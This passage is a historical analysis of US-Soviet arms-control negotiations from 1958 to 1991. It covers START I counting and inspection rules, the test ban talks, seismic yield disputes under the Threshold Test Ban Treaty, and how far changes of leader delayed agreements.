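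0.4 × T ÷ w

where T is the missile's throw-weight and w is the weight of the lightest re-entry vehicle, the cone that carries a warhead back through the atmosphere. If T is 4,000 kilograms and w is 300, the result is 5.3, and the missile counts as at least five warheads even if it has only ever flown with one.

A country could avoid this rule too, by presenting a new missile as a version of an old one. The negotiators therefore had to define a "new type" by changes that inspectors could measure, such as the length of the first stage or the launch weight. They also needed a way to check the throw-weight figure, and for this they used telemetry, the readings that a missile radios to the ground during a test. The other side can pick these up and work out what the missile lifted, unless the signal is encrypted. With limited exceptions, the treaty banned any practice that denied access to telemetry.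 It also required each side to hand over the tapes after every test flight, along with the data needed to interpret them and a record of the missile's acceleration.

### How the checking works

Verification under START I began with each government describing its own forces. Before signing, the two sides exchanged the numbers, locations and technical characteristics of their weapons, according to *START* (FAS, 1991), a fact sheet written in the week of the signing. The treaty required them to report changes such as movements, missile tests and exercises. *The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty and Its Verification* (Thomson, 1992), a study for the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, counts 82 kinds of notification. Each side used satellites to check the other's reports, and the treaty barred both from hiding weapons from the satellites. Seven times a year, each side could ask the other to bring mobile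 launchers and bombers at chosen bases into the open.

Inspectors look at what satellites cannot see. The State Department's *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* lists twelve kinds of START inspection, counting nine inspections and three exhibitions, at which the owner displays weapons for the other side to measure. Permanent monitoring of factories is not included in the twelve. Other descriptions of START give different totals, depending on what they include.

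| Kind | What inspectors check | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline data | The first declared figures | Once, in a four-month period |
| Data update | Later figures | 15 a year |
| New facility | A newly declared site | Within 60 days of notice |
| Suspect site | Secret assembly of mobile missiles | Within the 15 above |
| Re-entry vehicle | Warheads on one missile | 10 a year |
| Post-dispersal | Return of mobile missiles after an exercise | Up to 40% of the bases involved, at least one |
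| Conversion or elimination | Destruction or conversion of weapons | As it happens |
| Close-out | Closure of a site | Once per site |
| Formerly declared facility | That a closed site stays closed | 3 a year |
| Technical characteristics exhibition | Dimensions of each type of missile | Once per type or variant |
| Distinguishability exhibition | Features that tell bombers and cruise missiles apart | Once per type or variant |
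| Baseline exhibition | Bombers converted to other uses | Once each |

Most of the short-notice visits follow one timetable. The visiting side gives 16 hours' warning that a team is coming, without saying where it will go. Between four and 24 hours after landing, the team leader names the site. The host then has an hour to stop missiles, and anything big enough to hold one, from leaving, and nine hours to get the inspectors there. Up to ten inspectors have 24 hours to inspect the site, and they may examine only containers and buildings large enough for a missile or its first stage. Despite the name, "suspect site" inspections apply only to sites on an agreed list, and Thomson gives the number of sites as three on each side.

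Mobile missiles are harder to count than silos because they move, so START had inspectors count them as they left the factory. Up to 30 monitors could live at each plant, as at Votkinsk under the INF Treaty. START let the Americans monitor Votkinsk and Pavlograd, where Soviet workers assembled the SS-24, and let the Soviets monitor a plant at Promontory, Utah. Anything large enough to be a mobile missile had to leave through one gate with no more than one railway line. The plant could have two other road exits and up to four staff doors, each no wider than a metre. The protocol banned open tunnels under the perimeter and required the host to warn the monitors before putting up a crane within 20 metres of it. Each missile also carried a unique identifier that inspectors could read later in the field.

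### Counting warheads under a cover

Warhead inspections best show why the treaty text grew. Inspectors need to know only how many re-entry vehicles a given missile carries, but the owner does not want them to see the vehicles' shape or how they are mounted. The solution, in the State Department's *Procedures for Reentry Vehicle Inspections*, was to let the owner cover the vehicles and have inspectors count the objects under the covers.

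A silo inspection goes roughly as follows. Once the team leader names the base, crews there may no longer open silos or start work on the tops of missiles. The leader then picks one missile. Inspectors use a satellite receiver to confirm they are at the right silo, because many silos look alike from the ground, according to the official American analysis published by FAS. They watch from no more than 50 metres away while the crew opens the silo, and they check that vehicles coming and going carry no warheads. If the crew takes the missile's top section elsewhere, two inspectors may look into the silo for up to a minute to check that the whole section is gone, and the team follows the vehicle. The crew may then put covers on the section out of the inspectors' sight. Afterwards, the inspectors get up to 15 minutes to look at it from no more than five metres away.

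Each measure that protected secrets during warhead inspections also created a way to cheat, which required another rule. A cover could make two warheads look like one, so inspectors were allowed to examine covers beforehand and measure the hard ones. A crew working out of sight could remove a warhead, so inspectors searched the room before and after and either watched or sealed its exits. If the inspected country said an extra object was not a warhead, it had to prove it. Showing that the object gave off no radiation was not enough, because the treaty's definition of a re-entry vehicle did not require a nuclear weapon inside. A submarine going to another place for the inspection had to travel on the surface, where inspectors could see it.

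Even so, negotiations over the covers continued for years. A Defense Department document describes extra measurements of the SS-25's cover, modelled on a February 2006 demonstration at a Russian base, and gives the exact wording inspectors had to put in their reports.

The Inspection Protocol was one of START I's six protocols. At signing, it had 18 sections and 12 annexes, according to FAS's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*. Some of its length comes from routine matters such as visas, meals and who pays for the telephone. Some comes from intelligence concerns. For example, the protocol limited how often each side could change its list of inspectors, partly to reduce the work of the FBI, which had to check the background of every Soviet on the list.

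### Trying the measures before signing

When the talks resumed in June 1989, Bush said that verification might be the most complex issue left. On 19 June the White House proposed that the two countries start some of the measures without waiting for the treaty, to get practical experience and settle the remaining verification issues faster. They would post monitors at certain missile plants, exchange data on their forces, stop encrypting telemetry and rehearse the counting of warheads. They would also give notice of strategic exercises and show each other ways of tagging missiles. In Wyoming that September, Baker and Shevardnadze signed an agreement on the principles of such trials and a separate one on notice of exercises.

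The other five measures all have a counterpart in the finished treaty. It is harder to say how much time the trials saved, because the treaty was still 22 months away. But a crew and inspectors standing around an actual missile can probably settle the size of a cover or the viewing distance faster than delegations in Geneva. The two governments evidently found the approach useful, because on the day they signed START they also agreed to hold the exhibitions of missiles and bombers within 240 days, without waiting for entry into force.

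FAS's fact sheet says that the START negotiators, unlike those on INF, worked on verification alongside the limits. Putting off verification therefore cannot explain why START took so long. The limits themselves explain more, because START let each side keep thousands of warheads that inspectors had to be able to count.

### The last 104 issues

The FAS chronology lists no agreed step between the June 1990 summit and the signing. Both governments were also occupied with other matters, including the Gulf War. The State Department's historians write that after the war, with the Soviet economy in steep decline, Bush told his national security team to work quickly toward an agreement in time for a summer summit in Moscow.

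Near the end, senior officials from both countries met in Washington and announced that they had agreed on all the major issues and that the treaty would be signed on 31 July. Brooks, who was running the American delegation in Geneva, told the PIR Center that the delegation still needed Washington's permission to reach agreement on 104 issues. Because asking 104 times was out of the question, he told Washington that the delegation would settle all of them and report what it was doing, but would not consult on each one.

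The two chief negotiators then settled most of the 104 issues easily. They paired one that worried the Americans with one that worried the Soviets and sent each pair to their capitals as a package. Brooks says the pairing "didn't make any sense", but the capitals found a package easier to accept. Once, the Soviet negotiator said his delegation would not accept as many inspections as the Americans wanted, and suggested that Brooks ask for six so that the Soviets could offer two and they could settle on four. The delegations finished on 29 July, two days before the signing ceremony.

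This is one participant's memory, three decades later, and Brooks may have made the events sound neater than they were. If his account is broadly right, many of the issues were still open because someone in a capital had kept the right to decide them, and few were hard in themselves. But these were the issues left after nine years of work by people who knew the subject and each other. A new delegation with the same freedom in 1987 could not have settled the harder questions that quickly.

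### Months by cause

The 109 months divide roughly as follows.

| Period | Months | Limiting cause |
|---|---|---|
| June 1982 to December 1983 | 17 | No agreement on which weapons to cut |
| December 1983 to March 1985 | 15 | No talks |
| March 1985 to October 1986 | 19 | Linkage to missile defence; size of the cuts |
| October 1986 to September 1989 | 35½ | Linkage to missile defence; American demand to ban mobile missiles |
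| September 1989 to June 1990 | 8½ | Bombers, cruise missiles and mobile missiles |
| June 1990 to July 1991 | 14 | Technical rules and drafting; low priority until 1991 |

Some form of linkage lasted for 54 of the 109 months, so it would still account for the most time even if some of those months were attributed to the mobile missile dispute. The last row is the least certain. The order to sprint suggests that the two sides could have finished sooner if their leaders had pressed, but someone still had to write the pages of rules.

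### Was the detail necessary?

Brooks now thinks that much of the treaty's detail was unnecessary. American officials at the time were sure that the Soviet Union would cheat, and one colleague said it would do so on principle, even against its own interest. The treaty limits things like the number of missiles on static display and the number of silos at test ranges because the Americans could imagine the Soviets declaring a test range with a hundred silos. Brooks believes the Soviets almost certainly had no such plans. New START, the successor treaty of 2010, is much shorter, partly because Washington knew by then that none of this had happened. It has two kinds of inspection, compared with nine in START, not counting exhibitions.

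Some of the detail was justified. The treaty allowed photographs of the weapons on display, and Brooks's team wanted five of each, from the left, right, front, back and above. The Soviets allowed only the one from the left and promised another four after the treaty took effect. When the Americans came back, their hosts let them take four more photographs of the left side, because that was what the text said. A short treaty would have led to arguments at every base with a partner who read the text so literally.

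The comparison with New START is also a little unfair to START. New START's negotiators could leave things out because they had fifteen years of inspections behind them and much smaller forces to inspect. Thomson predicted in 1992 that START's procedures would serve for later cuts, and START II, which cut warheads further, soon relied on them. Its negotiators wrote the whole text between the American election of November 1992 and the signing on 3 January 1993.

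According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, the United States has usually considered a treaty effectively verifiable if it could detect militarily significant violations in time to respond. By that standard, counting the warheads on missiles and watching the factories were plainly useful. Limiting missiles in museums was hardly useful, though a hundred undeclared silos would have been militarily significant if anyone had built them.

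Even a much shorter treaty would not have saved much time. Until September 1989, the dispute over missile defence would have held up a treaty of any length. The two sides then spent eight months on bombers, cruise missiles and mobile missiles, which they had to settle however short the protocols were. Shorter rules could therefore have saved at most the last 14 months, and part of that time passed before the leaders made the treaty a priority.

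## Was verification held up by science or by secrecy?

Verification can take time because no method exists yet, or because one party will not admit the people or instruments that an existing method requires. The INF negotiators faced the first problem when they wrote a right to X-ray missile canisters into their treaty before anyone had built a suitable machine. Research can supply a missing method in advance, but it does little about a government that refuses access. Limits on nuclear tests are a good case for separating these causes, because seismologists could say how well they detected explosions, and Washington and Moscow argued over the answers from 1958 to 1990.

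### Explosions and earthquakes

An atmospheric nuclear test spreads radioactive debris that other countries can sample. An underground test may leave only a seismic signal, which can look like an earthquake if the explosion is small. In the summer of 1958, scientists from both blocs met in Geneva to work out what a monitoring network could do. They concluded that 170 control posts could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton (the force of 1,000 tons of TNT) and 90 per cent of underground tests down to five kilotons (Burr and Montford, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, 2003). They left open who would staff the posts and who would decide when to send inspectors to a suspicious site. On 31 October, the American, British and Soviet governments opened talks on a permanent ban.

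In January 1959 the Americans announced that, according to a U.S. Air Force study of new underground tests, earthquakes were harder to tell from explosions, and small earthquakes more common, than the Geneva experts' report had assumed. Soviet delegates called the news a diversion and refused to discuss it. The Air Force had in fact greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes. Some of its own scientists suspected as much, but the work was so highly classified that the error took several years to come out.

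The United States based the number of inspections it demanded on the estimated number of earthquakes. In the early 1960s the standard figure was 20 inspections a year, a one-in-five sample of the unidentified seismic events on Soviet territory, which implies about 100 of them a year. An earthquake estimate that was twice the true number would have doubled the quota.

The two sides nonetheless came close. Moscow had at first wanted a veto over inspections, but in May 1959 Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev suggested a fixed annual number instead. By the spring of 1960 the negotiators had agreed to ban all tests except small underground ones, and to suspend those for a time. They still had to settle the number of inspections and the length of the suspension. Sokov describes these talks as having no prospect of progress, which is too bleak for those months. On 1 May Soviet forces shot down an American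 U-2 spy plane, which ended hopes of a deal at that month's summit, and in September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed testing.

At the end of 1962, Khrushchev offered two or three inspections a year, and President Kennedy replied that he was encouraged to see Moscow accept inspection in principle (The American Presidency Project, 1963). The American figure had meanwhile fallen from 20 to between eight and ten, and then to seven, and Kennedy was willing to consider five. Better instruments probably helped to lower it. In July 1962 the chief American delegate, Arthur Dean, had said that international control stations on Soviet soil might become unnecessary (*Towards a Test Ban*, The Harvard Crimson, March 1963), but the administration disowned the remark. Science did not fix the final numbers, however. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an article on what arms control can teach those designing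 limits on AI, describes both three and seven as political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept.

Khrushchev objected to inspectors because of secrecy, not seismology. He wrote in his memoirs that they would have discovered "that we were in a relatively weak position". He also complained, with some justification, that Western scientists wanted to bring in spies. In early 1959 President Eisenhower spoke of the importance of getting "qualified observers" into the Soviet Union, and the hope of opening up Soviet society influenced American policy on inspection.

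### Ten days in July 1963

A ban that left out underground tests would avoid the quarrel, and Washington had suggested versions of one in 1959, 1961 and 1962. Khrushchev rejected the idea until the late spring of 1963, then accepted it in a speech on 2 July, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. On 15 July he told the American and British envoys, Averell Harriman and Lord Hailsham, that he was withdrawing his earlier offer of inspections and would allow none. The envoys answered that their governments would accept, as a first step, a ban in the atmosphere, in space and under water without inspection, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the meeting. The three delegations initialled the text ten days later.

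No advance in seismology explains that timing. The Cuban missile crisis of the previous autumn had made both leaders keener on a test ban, Kennedy had called for better relations in a June speech that Khrushchev admired, and Moscow's quarrel with China was getting worse. Harriman thought Khrushchev wanted the treaty partly to isolate Beijing. Eisenhower had proposed an atmospheric ban in April 1959, 51 months before the Moscow talks. The delay came from Soviet refusal of a partial ban and from efforts by all three governments to get a complete one.

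The state of detection did affect what the treaty covered. According to a history by the American arms control agency, in the LBJ Presidential Library's *Comprehensive Test Ban* (2025), a complete ban was impossible in 1963 because the two sides disagreed about how to verify a ban on underground tests. Both superpowers then moved their tests underground.

### Measuring 150 kilotons

President Nixon and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty on 3 July 1974. It limited underground weapon tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Any explosion near that size is easy to detect from abroad, so the dispute moved from whether a test had taken place to how big it was.

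van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, trace how the two leaders arrived at the limit. They could not finish an agreement on strategic weapons in time for their summit and wanted something to sign. The American arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons, and Nixon proposed 100. Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, then raised the figure to 150 because the defense secretary insisted on it. Foreign seismic stations could have monitored any of the three.

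To estimate a yield, analysts measure the first seismic waves at many stations, average the results into a magnitude M, and solve for the yield q, in kilotons, in

M = A + B log q + bias correction

A and B are constants fitted to past explosions of known yield. The American constants came from tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara, where hot rock deep underground weakens the waves. The rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmits them better, so the same explosion looks larger there. American scientists saw how large this effect could be in 1965, when the Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska.

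When the 150-kiloton limit took effect in 1976, the Air Force began reporting Soviet tests well above it. Its scientific panel agreed in 1977 that the estimates needed a bias correction, but recommended one about half as large as the data suggested, to avoid underestimating any Soviet test. From 1981 the American government accused Moscow of "likely" violations. With the best estimate of the correction, a few Soviet tests still appear to exceed the limit, but all of them are within the scatter expected from tests at or below it.

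The 1974 treaty already contained a remedy. It required each side to give the other the yields of two tests in each geologically distinct area, which would have let analysts calibrate the formula for Soviet rock. But the exchange was due only on ratification, which some senators opposed because they doubted the yield estimates. The two governments did not exchange the data until June 1988.

Analysts could also have reduced the error by combining different kinds of seismic wave. If one method is accurate to within a factor K, then Z independent methods of the same quality are together accurate to within

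F = K^(1/√Z)

American officials quoted an uncertainty factor of 2 for the standard method of measuring a test's yield, meaning that 95 per cent of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Combining two methods reduces the factor to 1.6, and combining three reduces it to 1.5. Defense Department witnesses nonetheless kept using 2, and told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might have been 300. The chance of a 300-kiloton test measuring 150 or less is under one in 40, and a country that cheated with such a test would run the same risk of it appearing to exceed 600 kilotons.

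President Reagan asked to renegotiate verification around a method called CORRTEX. Engineers drill a hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower a cable into it. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and how fast the cable shortens gives the yield. The administration claimed it was accurate to within a factor of 1.3 for explosions above 50 kilotons in familiar rock. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1988 that well-calibrated seismic measurements would be about as accurate.

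Specialists from the two countries' weapons laboratories met in Geneva in 1987 to help the diplomats. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, they agreed that each country would set off one explosion at its own test site in 1988, in Nevada and at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, while the other measured it there. CORRTEX measured the Nevada explosion at between 155 and 163 kilotons, which looked like an American violation, while distant Soviet seismic stations measured it at 140. The CORRTEX reading was within its stated margin of error, so the experiment did not discredit CORRTEX, but the seismic method had clearly done about as well.

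The new protocols of 1990 provided for both seismic monitoring of tests planned above 50 kilotons and measurement of the shock wave, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. They also had to define a test, because several bombs can go off almost together. In the text reproduced by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, explosions inside a circle two kilometres across and within a tenth of a second count as one test. The treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990, more than sixteen years after it was signed.

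### Were the doubts a pretext?

van der Vink and Paine think so. In their account, governments that wanted to keep testing used the yield dispute to put off a complete ban, and the best evidence is how often Washington turned down data that would have settled it. In 1979 American negotiators proposed a seismic station at Obninsk, near Moscow. The Soviet side accepted, and Washington then withdrew the offer, citing export controls imposed after the invasion of Afghanistan. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, arranged with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put three stations around the Kazakhstan test site. When members of Congress proposed twelve official stations the next year, the White House refused, while complaining that seismologists had no hard data from Soviet territory.

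Frank Gaffney, who opposed a complete ban and had just left a senior arms control post at the Pentagon, wrote in 1988 that some officials saw the limitations of CORRTEX as advantages. CORRTEX cannot detect a secret test, because someone has to drill the hole beforehand. These officials reasoned that the longer the two sides spent on it, the easier it would be to resist a complete ban.

Paine worked for the NRDC, which had installed the stations and sued the American government for Soviet yield data, so one of the two accusers was a party to the dispute. The doubts also had a real basis in the 1970s, when nobody outside the Soviet Union had calibrated its test sites and American planners did not expect to get stations there. The charge that verification was a pretext also doesn't explain why President Carter set the treaty aside. He wanted a complete ban and feared that senators would attach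 conditions to the smaller treaty. The Congressional Research Service calls the judgement of compliance "essentially a political, rather than technical, process", so the same vote can come from honest caution or from opposition to a treaty.

The accusation that verification was a pretext is convincing from 1981 on. The Reagan administration said openly that further limits on testing were against the national interest, and a government worried mainly about uncertain yields would have wanted the twelve stations. But the delay did less harm than its length suggests, because both countries said they were observing the 150-kiloton limit throughout.

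### Openness and exposure

Khrushchev's fear of inspectors is an example of a more general problem. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) model a deal between a state that might secretly arm and a rival that watches it. The rival must be likely enough to catch cheating to deter it, but what it learns must not help it so much in a war or an arms race that it would gain by breaking the deal.

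The condition that cheating should not pay is, in slightly simplified notation,

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

S is the total value the deal creates for both parties, and G is what the cheater gains from having the new weapons instead of being punished. An attempt to arm costs k and succeeds in a given period with probability λ. The rival detects a failed attempt with probability τ, and δ discounts the future. The left side of the inequality is what the cheater could lose, and the right side is what it could gain. If an attempt has a one-in-ten chance of success and G is five times S, the rival must detect at least 44 per cent of failed attempts, leaving out the cost and the discount.

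The two states can agree without inspections if satellites and seismometers abroad already make τ high enough to deter cheating. Otherwise they need inspectors, who raise τ but also learn other things of military use. A deal is then possible only if the lowest τ that deters cheating is below the highest τ that the inspected state can safely allow. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspectors learned nothing else of military use, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

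The 1963 treaty fits the model well. According to an American paper from that year, quoted in Coe and Vaynman's online appendix, the main Soviet worry about inspection was that it might reveal targets. The governments banned only the tests that each could monitor from outside the other's territory. The model explains the size of the gap less well. A Soviet government that could accept three visits a year was unlikely to be ruined by five, and the American minimum kept falling. Coe and Vaynman also argue that hawks at home can block agreements only because the trade-off rules out monitoring good enough to satisfy them. But the American Joint Chiefs of Staff argued in April 1963 that superiority in nuclear weapons required testing in all environments, an objection that even perfect monitoring would not have met.

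The 1974 signing of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty fits the model, since both sides expected to rely on seismic measurements. The 1980s do not, because the model assumes that the monitoring side wants access, and by then the Soviet Union was offering access and the United States was declining some of it. Moscow's attitude changed under Gorbachev, which fits better with Vaynman's later argument that political upheaval at home can make agreements possible, as summarised in New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026).

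### What research could have saved

Verification was in dispute for about 176 months in the two cases, 57 during the test ban talks and 119 between Reagan's inauguration in January 1981 and December 1990. The count excludes the years between 1974 and 1981, which were mostly spent on a companion treaty on peaceful explosions and on Carter's attempt at a complete ban.

Missing knowledge explains perhaps 15 months of the test ban talks, from the mistaken announcement of January 1959 to the near-agreement of spring 1960. For the threshold treaty, it explains at most the three and a half years or so from the Geneva meeting of 1987 to entry into force. Together these are about a third of the total. The true share is probably lower, because the Soviet test sites could have been calibrated with figures that Moscow already had. Counting only the year or so that the joint experiment took, instead of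 the three and a half years, lowers the share to about 15 per cent. The remaining delay came from refused access and reluctance to accept a limit, and research would not have shortened it.

Research done early can change what a treaty covers. As Daley notes, an international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing methods that later went into the complete test ban of 1996. The methods were therefore ready when governments decided to negotiate. In July 1963, seismologists could not yet identify small underground explosions from abroad. If they could have, that year's treaty would probably have come no sooner, but Kennedy and Khrushchev would have had the option of banning those tests too.

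## How much time was lost to changes of leader and elections?

Between 1968 and 1989 the American presidency changed hands five times. Leonid Brezhnev led the Soviet Union from 1964 until he died in November 1982, and the next two leaders had both died by March 1985. Four of the five American changes stopped work on arms control for months. The Soviet deaths hardly interrupted meetings, but they left the Soviet Union without a leader ready to change its position.

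### From Johnson to Nixon

By the summer of 1968 the two governments had agreed to negotiate on both long-range missiles and the defences against them. Kosygin (1968), in *Text of letter from Chairman of the USSR Council of Minister*, proposed to President Johnson that delegations start work in Geneva on 30 September. The White House planned a summit announcement for 21 August, but Warsaw Pact troops invaded Czechoslovakia the day before. Talks on the same subject opened on 17 November 1969, thirteen and a half months after the date Kosygin had proposed.

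The invasion explains only part of that gap. By September Johnson was again asking Moscow about a summit, and in mid-November his adviser Walt Rostow reported that the Soviet side was "clearly ready to go", according to the State Department's summary of the documents. By then Richard Nixon had won the election. Defense Secretary Clark Clifford urged Johnson to go ahead, warning that "it could be a year before a Nixon team is ready". Nixon let Moscow know he objected, and Johnson gave up the idea in December. The summit might not have happened anyway, because the Kremlin never gave a firm answer on the dates Washington suggested.

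Nixon's officials then spent months preparing. In May 1969 Kissinger told Nixon, in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, that the allies were worried about having enough time for consultation. He wanted Moscow and critics at home to understand that Washington was "not deliberately delaying". This was not quite candid, since Nixon and Kissinger saw the talks as a source of leverage on other subjects, according to the State Department's volume on SALT I. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, had noticed this. Kissinger's *Memorandum of Conversation with Ambassador Dobrynin* (1969) records Dobrynin's remark in June that the offer of talks had come only after discussions on the Middle East and Vietnam were under way.

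On 11 June Secretary of State William Rogers offered to start on 30 or 31 July, according to a State Department note. Moscow took more than four months to reply. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that in the second half of October Dobrynin brought Nixon a proposal to start on 17 November. Of the thirteen and a half months, nearly four passed before Nixon took office, a little over six went on American preparation, and three and a half followed the date Rogers offered. Clifford's forecast was about right, though Moscow was responsible for part of the wait.

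### SALT II under three presidents

The SALT II negotiations lasted 79 months, from November 1972 to June 1979, and the first change of president did not delay them. Nixon resigned in August 1974. Gerald Ford kept Kissinger as secretary of state, and the State Department's historians write that Ford "accepted the U.S. position as he found it". Within four months, Ford and Brezhnev agreed at Vladivostok to limit each side to 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, of which 1,320 could be launchers for missiles with several separately aimed warheads (MIRVs). A Reagan Library document attributes the breakthrough partly to Soviet hopes of a constructive relationship with the new president.

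American cruise missiles and a Soviet bomber that NATO called Backfire remained in dispute. In January 1976 Kissinger was close to an agreement in Moscow, according to *Kissinger to Ford* (Burr 2014), but the Pentagon opposed it and Ford backed a new offer that postponed the hardest questions. Brezhnev replied by letter on 17 March that the offer was partly a step backward, but that the two sides could finish the remaining work very quickly. A Soviet diplomat told reporters that it could take two months. Kissinger told Ford there was nothing in the letter, according to a White House memorandum of 18 March 1976.

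Ford said the same day that he might have to suspend the talks for the rest of the year, according to the White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1976). He was fighting Ronald Reagan for the Republican nomination, and the Office of the Historian's *1969–1976* attributes the slowdown to that challenge. Brezhnev seems to have suspected something similar, since his letter had urged Ford not to give in to "momentary considerations". Jimmy Carter took office in January 1977, ten months after Ford's remark.

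Carter wanted much deeper cuts and spoke of "wiping the slate clean" of Kissinger's packages. In March he sent his secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, to Moscow with two proposals, both reproduced in the Soviet record, *Talks Between A.A.Gromyko and Cyrus Vance* (1977). The first would have cut the overall ceiling to between 1,800 and 2,000 and the MIRV ceiling to between 1,100 and 1,200. It would also have allowed 150 heavy missiles (only the Soviet Union was building modern ones) and banned new land-based intercontinental missiles. The second kept the Vladivostok numbers and left cruise missiles and Backfire for later.

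Neither proposal had much chance. Brezhnev had already objected to the deeper cuts in a letter of 25 February, and on 21 March Dobrynin told Vance that neither proposal offered a real basis for agreement, according to a Soviet record published by the Wilson Center (1977). The second proposal resembled the offer that Moscow had called a step backward a year earlier. Brezhnev rejected both on 30 March. Vance had expected objections and a counterproposal, and wrote in his memoirs that the "vehemence and finality" of the refusal angered him (quoted in the Office of the Historian's *January–May 1977*). Carter described the proposals to reporters the day Brezhnev refused them (*SALT Negotiations With the Soviet Union*, 1977). Gromyko later complained that such quick public comments had forced Moscow to respond.

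Besides arguing about the numbers, Gromyko asked Vance in Moscow whether the next American government would also "throw everything that we have been able to agree upon into the bin". He said the Soviet government was now wondering whether it had conceded too much by leaving American forces near Soviet borders out of the deal, and he reserved the right to raise them again. He also warned against postponing limits on cruise missiles, because a weapon is many times harder to restrict once a country has developed and deployed it. Gromyko had an interest in holding Washington to terms he liked, but his warnings show two problems with a new government reopening a bargain. The other side can reopen it too, and weapons development continues in the meantime.

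Vance and Gromyko met again in Geneva on 18 May, seven weeks after the rejection. Vance proposed a treaty to last until 1985, a two-year interim agreement and a statement of principles for later talks. Gromyko would accept only the treaty and a protocol, according to a State Department note, and that gave the negotiators a framework. NZPA's *Brezhnev says U.S. has stalled talks* reported that Brezhnev still complained of "no serious forward movement". The later draft set the ceiling at 2,250, which was 150 below the Vladivostok figure. Carter had asked for a cut of 400 to 600, and Time called the new ceiling much more modest than his aim.

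By the strictest count, the 1976 campaign and Carter's new start took 14 of the 79 months. The total rises to 39 if the two sides could have finished in the spring of 1976. Kissinger told Ford in December 1975 that an agreement was "within our grasp", and Gromyko later told Vance that they could have settled the remaining issues at least a year earlier. Dobrynin thought that Carter had given up an agreement he could have had. But the Pentagon would have opposed that agreement in any year, and the negotiators needed another 25 months after May 1977, partly for the same two weapons. *Jimmy Carter and SALT II* (American Diplomacy, 1996) argues more generally that nuclear forces involved so many resources and organisations that the US-Soviet relationship resisted sudden change under any president. The lower figure is safer, though some of those 25 months were probably spent repairing the damage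 of March 1977.

### The 1980 election and the 1989 review

When Reagan defeated Carter in November 1980, SALT II was stalled in the Senate and the US and Soviet governments had held preliminary discussions on INF. Reagan did not revive the treaty. The INF talks opened ten months after his inauguration, with the zero option as the US proposal, and the START talks opened after seventeen. The delay probably made little difference to INF, because the Soviet government was in no hurry for a deal.

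George H. W. Bush paused START for five months to review the policy, although he had been Reagan's vice president. Staffing alone appears to have taken most of that time, judging by the dates in the Office of the Historian's list of officials. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney took office on 21 March 1989. The arms control agency had no permanent director between mid-March and 12 May. The White House official in charge of arms control started on 5 June, and Richard Burt, the new head of the delegation, on 15 June. The talks resumed in June with the ceilings unchanged. The dispute over missile defence would have held up the treaty even without the pause.

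The table counts months from the point when work stopped, or was due to start, until it resumed.

| Change or election | On the table before | On the table after | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson to Nixon, 1968–69 | Talks on missiles and missile defences | The same | 13½ |
| Nixon to Ford, 1974 | Nixon's SALT II position | The same, then the Vladivostok ceilings | 0 |
| 1976 campaign | Near-agreement on SALT II | Nothing new until 1977 | 10 |
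| Ford to Carter, 1977 | Vladivostok ceilings | Deeper cuts, rejected; then a treaty and protocol | 4 |
| Carter to Reagan, 1980–81 | SALT II in the Senate; preliminary INF talks | Zero option | about 12 |
| Reagan to Bush, 1989 | START ceilings, linked to missile defence | The same, with trial inspections | 5 |

The total is about 40 of the 294 months between the hotline and the INF Treaty, excluding 1989, which came after the treaty. This overstates the effect of American politics because it includes the months after the invasion of Czechoslovakia and the wait for Moscow's reply in 1969.

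### Three deaths in Moscow

Brezhnev died on 10 November 1982, Yuri Andropov on 9 February 1984 and Konstantin Chernenko on 10 March 1985. The INF talks continued after Brezhnev's death. The new talks in Geneva opened on schedule, two days after Chernenko died.

The ageing Soviet leadership could still make major decisions. Soviet negotiators walked out of talks while Andropov was gravely ill, and under Chernenko the government agreed to return. It did so sixteen days after Reagan's re-election in November 1984, so Soviet leaders may have been waiting to see whether they would face a different president.

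One reason for the continuity was Gromyko, who was foreign minister from 1957 until July 1985. When Vance cited the Vladivostok papers in 1977, Gromyko replied that he did not need to read the minutes because he had been in the room. With that experience, the ministry did not need six months to review its own files. But it also had little reason to question positions that Gromyko had defended for years. Across the three successions, the Soviet side kept its main demand that British and French missiles should count.

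### Did agreement wait for Gorbachev?

The strongest evidence for Gorbachev's personal importance is that he accepted terms his predecessors had refused. In 1977 Gromyko told Vance that Moscow would "object categorically" to discussing the SS-20 in the strategic talks, and ten years later Gorbachev agreed to destroy every one. Brezhnev turned down a limit of 150 heavy missiles, but Gorbachev accepted 154 in December 1987. He also accepted a ceiling of 1,600 launchers and bombers, lower than anything Carter had proposed. Bohlen and colleagues write that he thought Soviet diplomacy moved too slowly and questioned how much the country spent on its military.

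The comparison is somewhat unfair to Brezhnev. Carter's government was two months old and had just discarded an agreement, and its offer left the United States free to build cruise missiles that Moscow wanted to ban. Brezhnev may have objected to how Carter made the offer as much as to its numbers.

Those who put more weight on circumstances point to the Soviet economy, NATO's deployments and Reagan's greater interest in arms reductions during his second term. Sokov sees a parallel with the 1963 test ban, since Moscow decided to resume talks once the worst of the 1983 tension had passed. The best evidence for this view is that Chernenko's government had arranged the return to Geneva before Gorbachev took over. Reagan's change is harder to see in the American terms on INF, which ended close to where they had begun.

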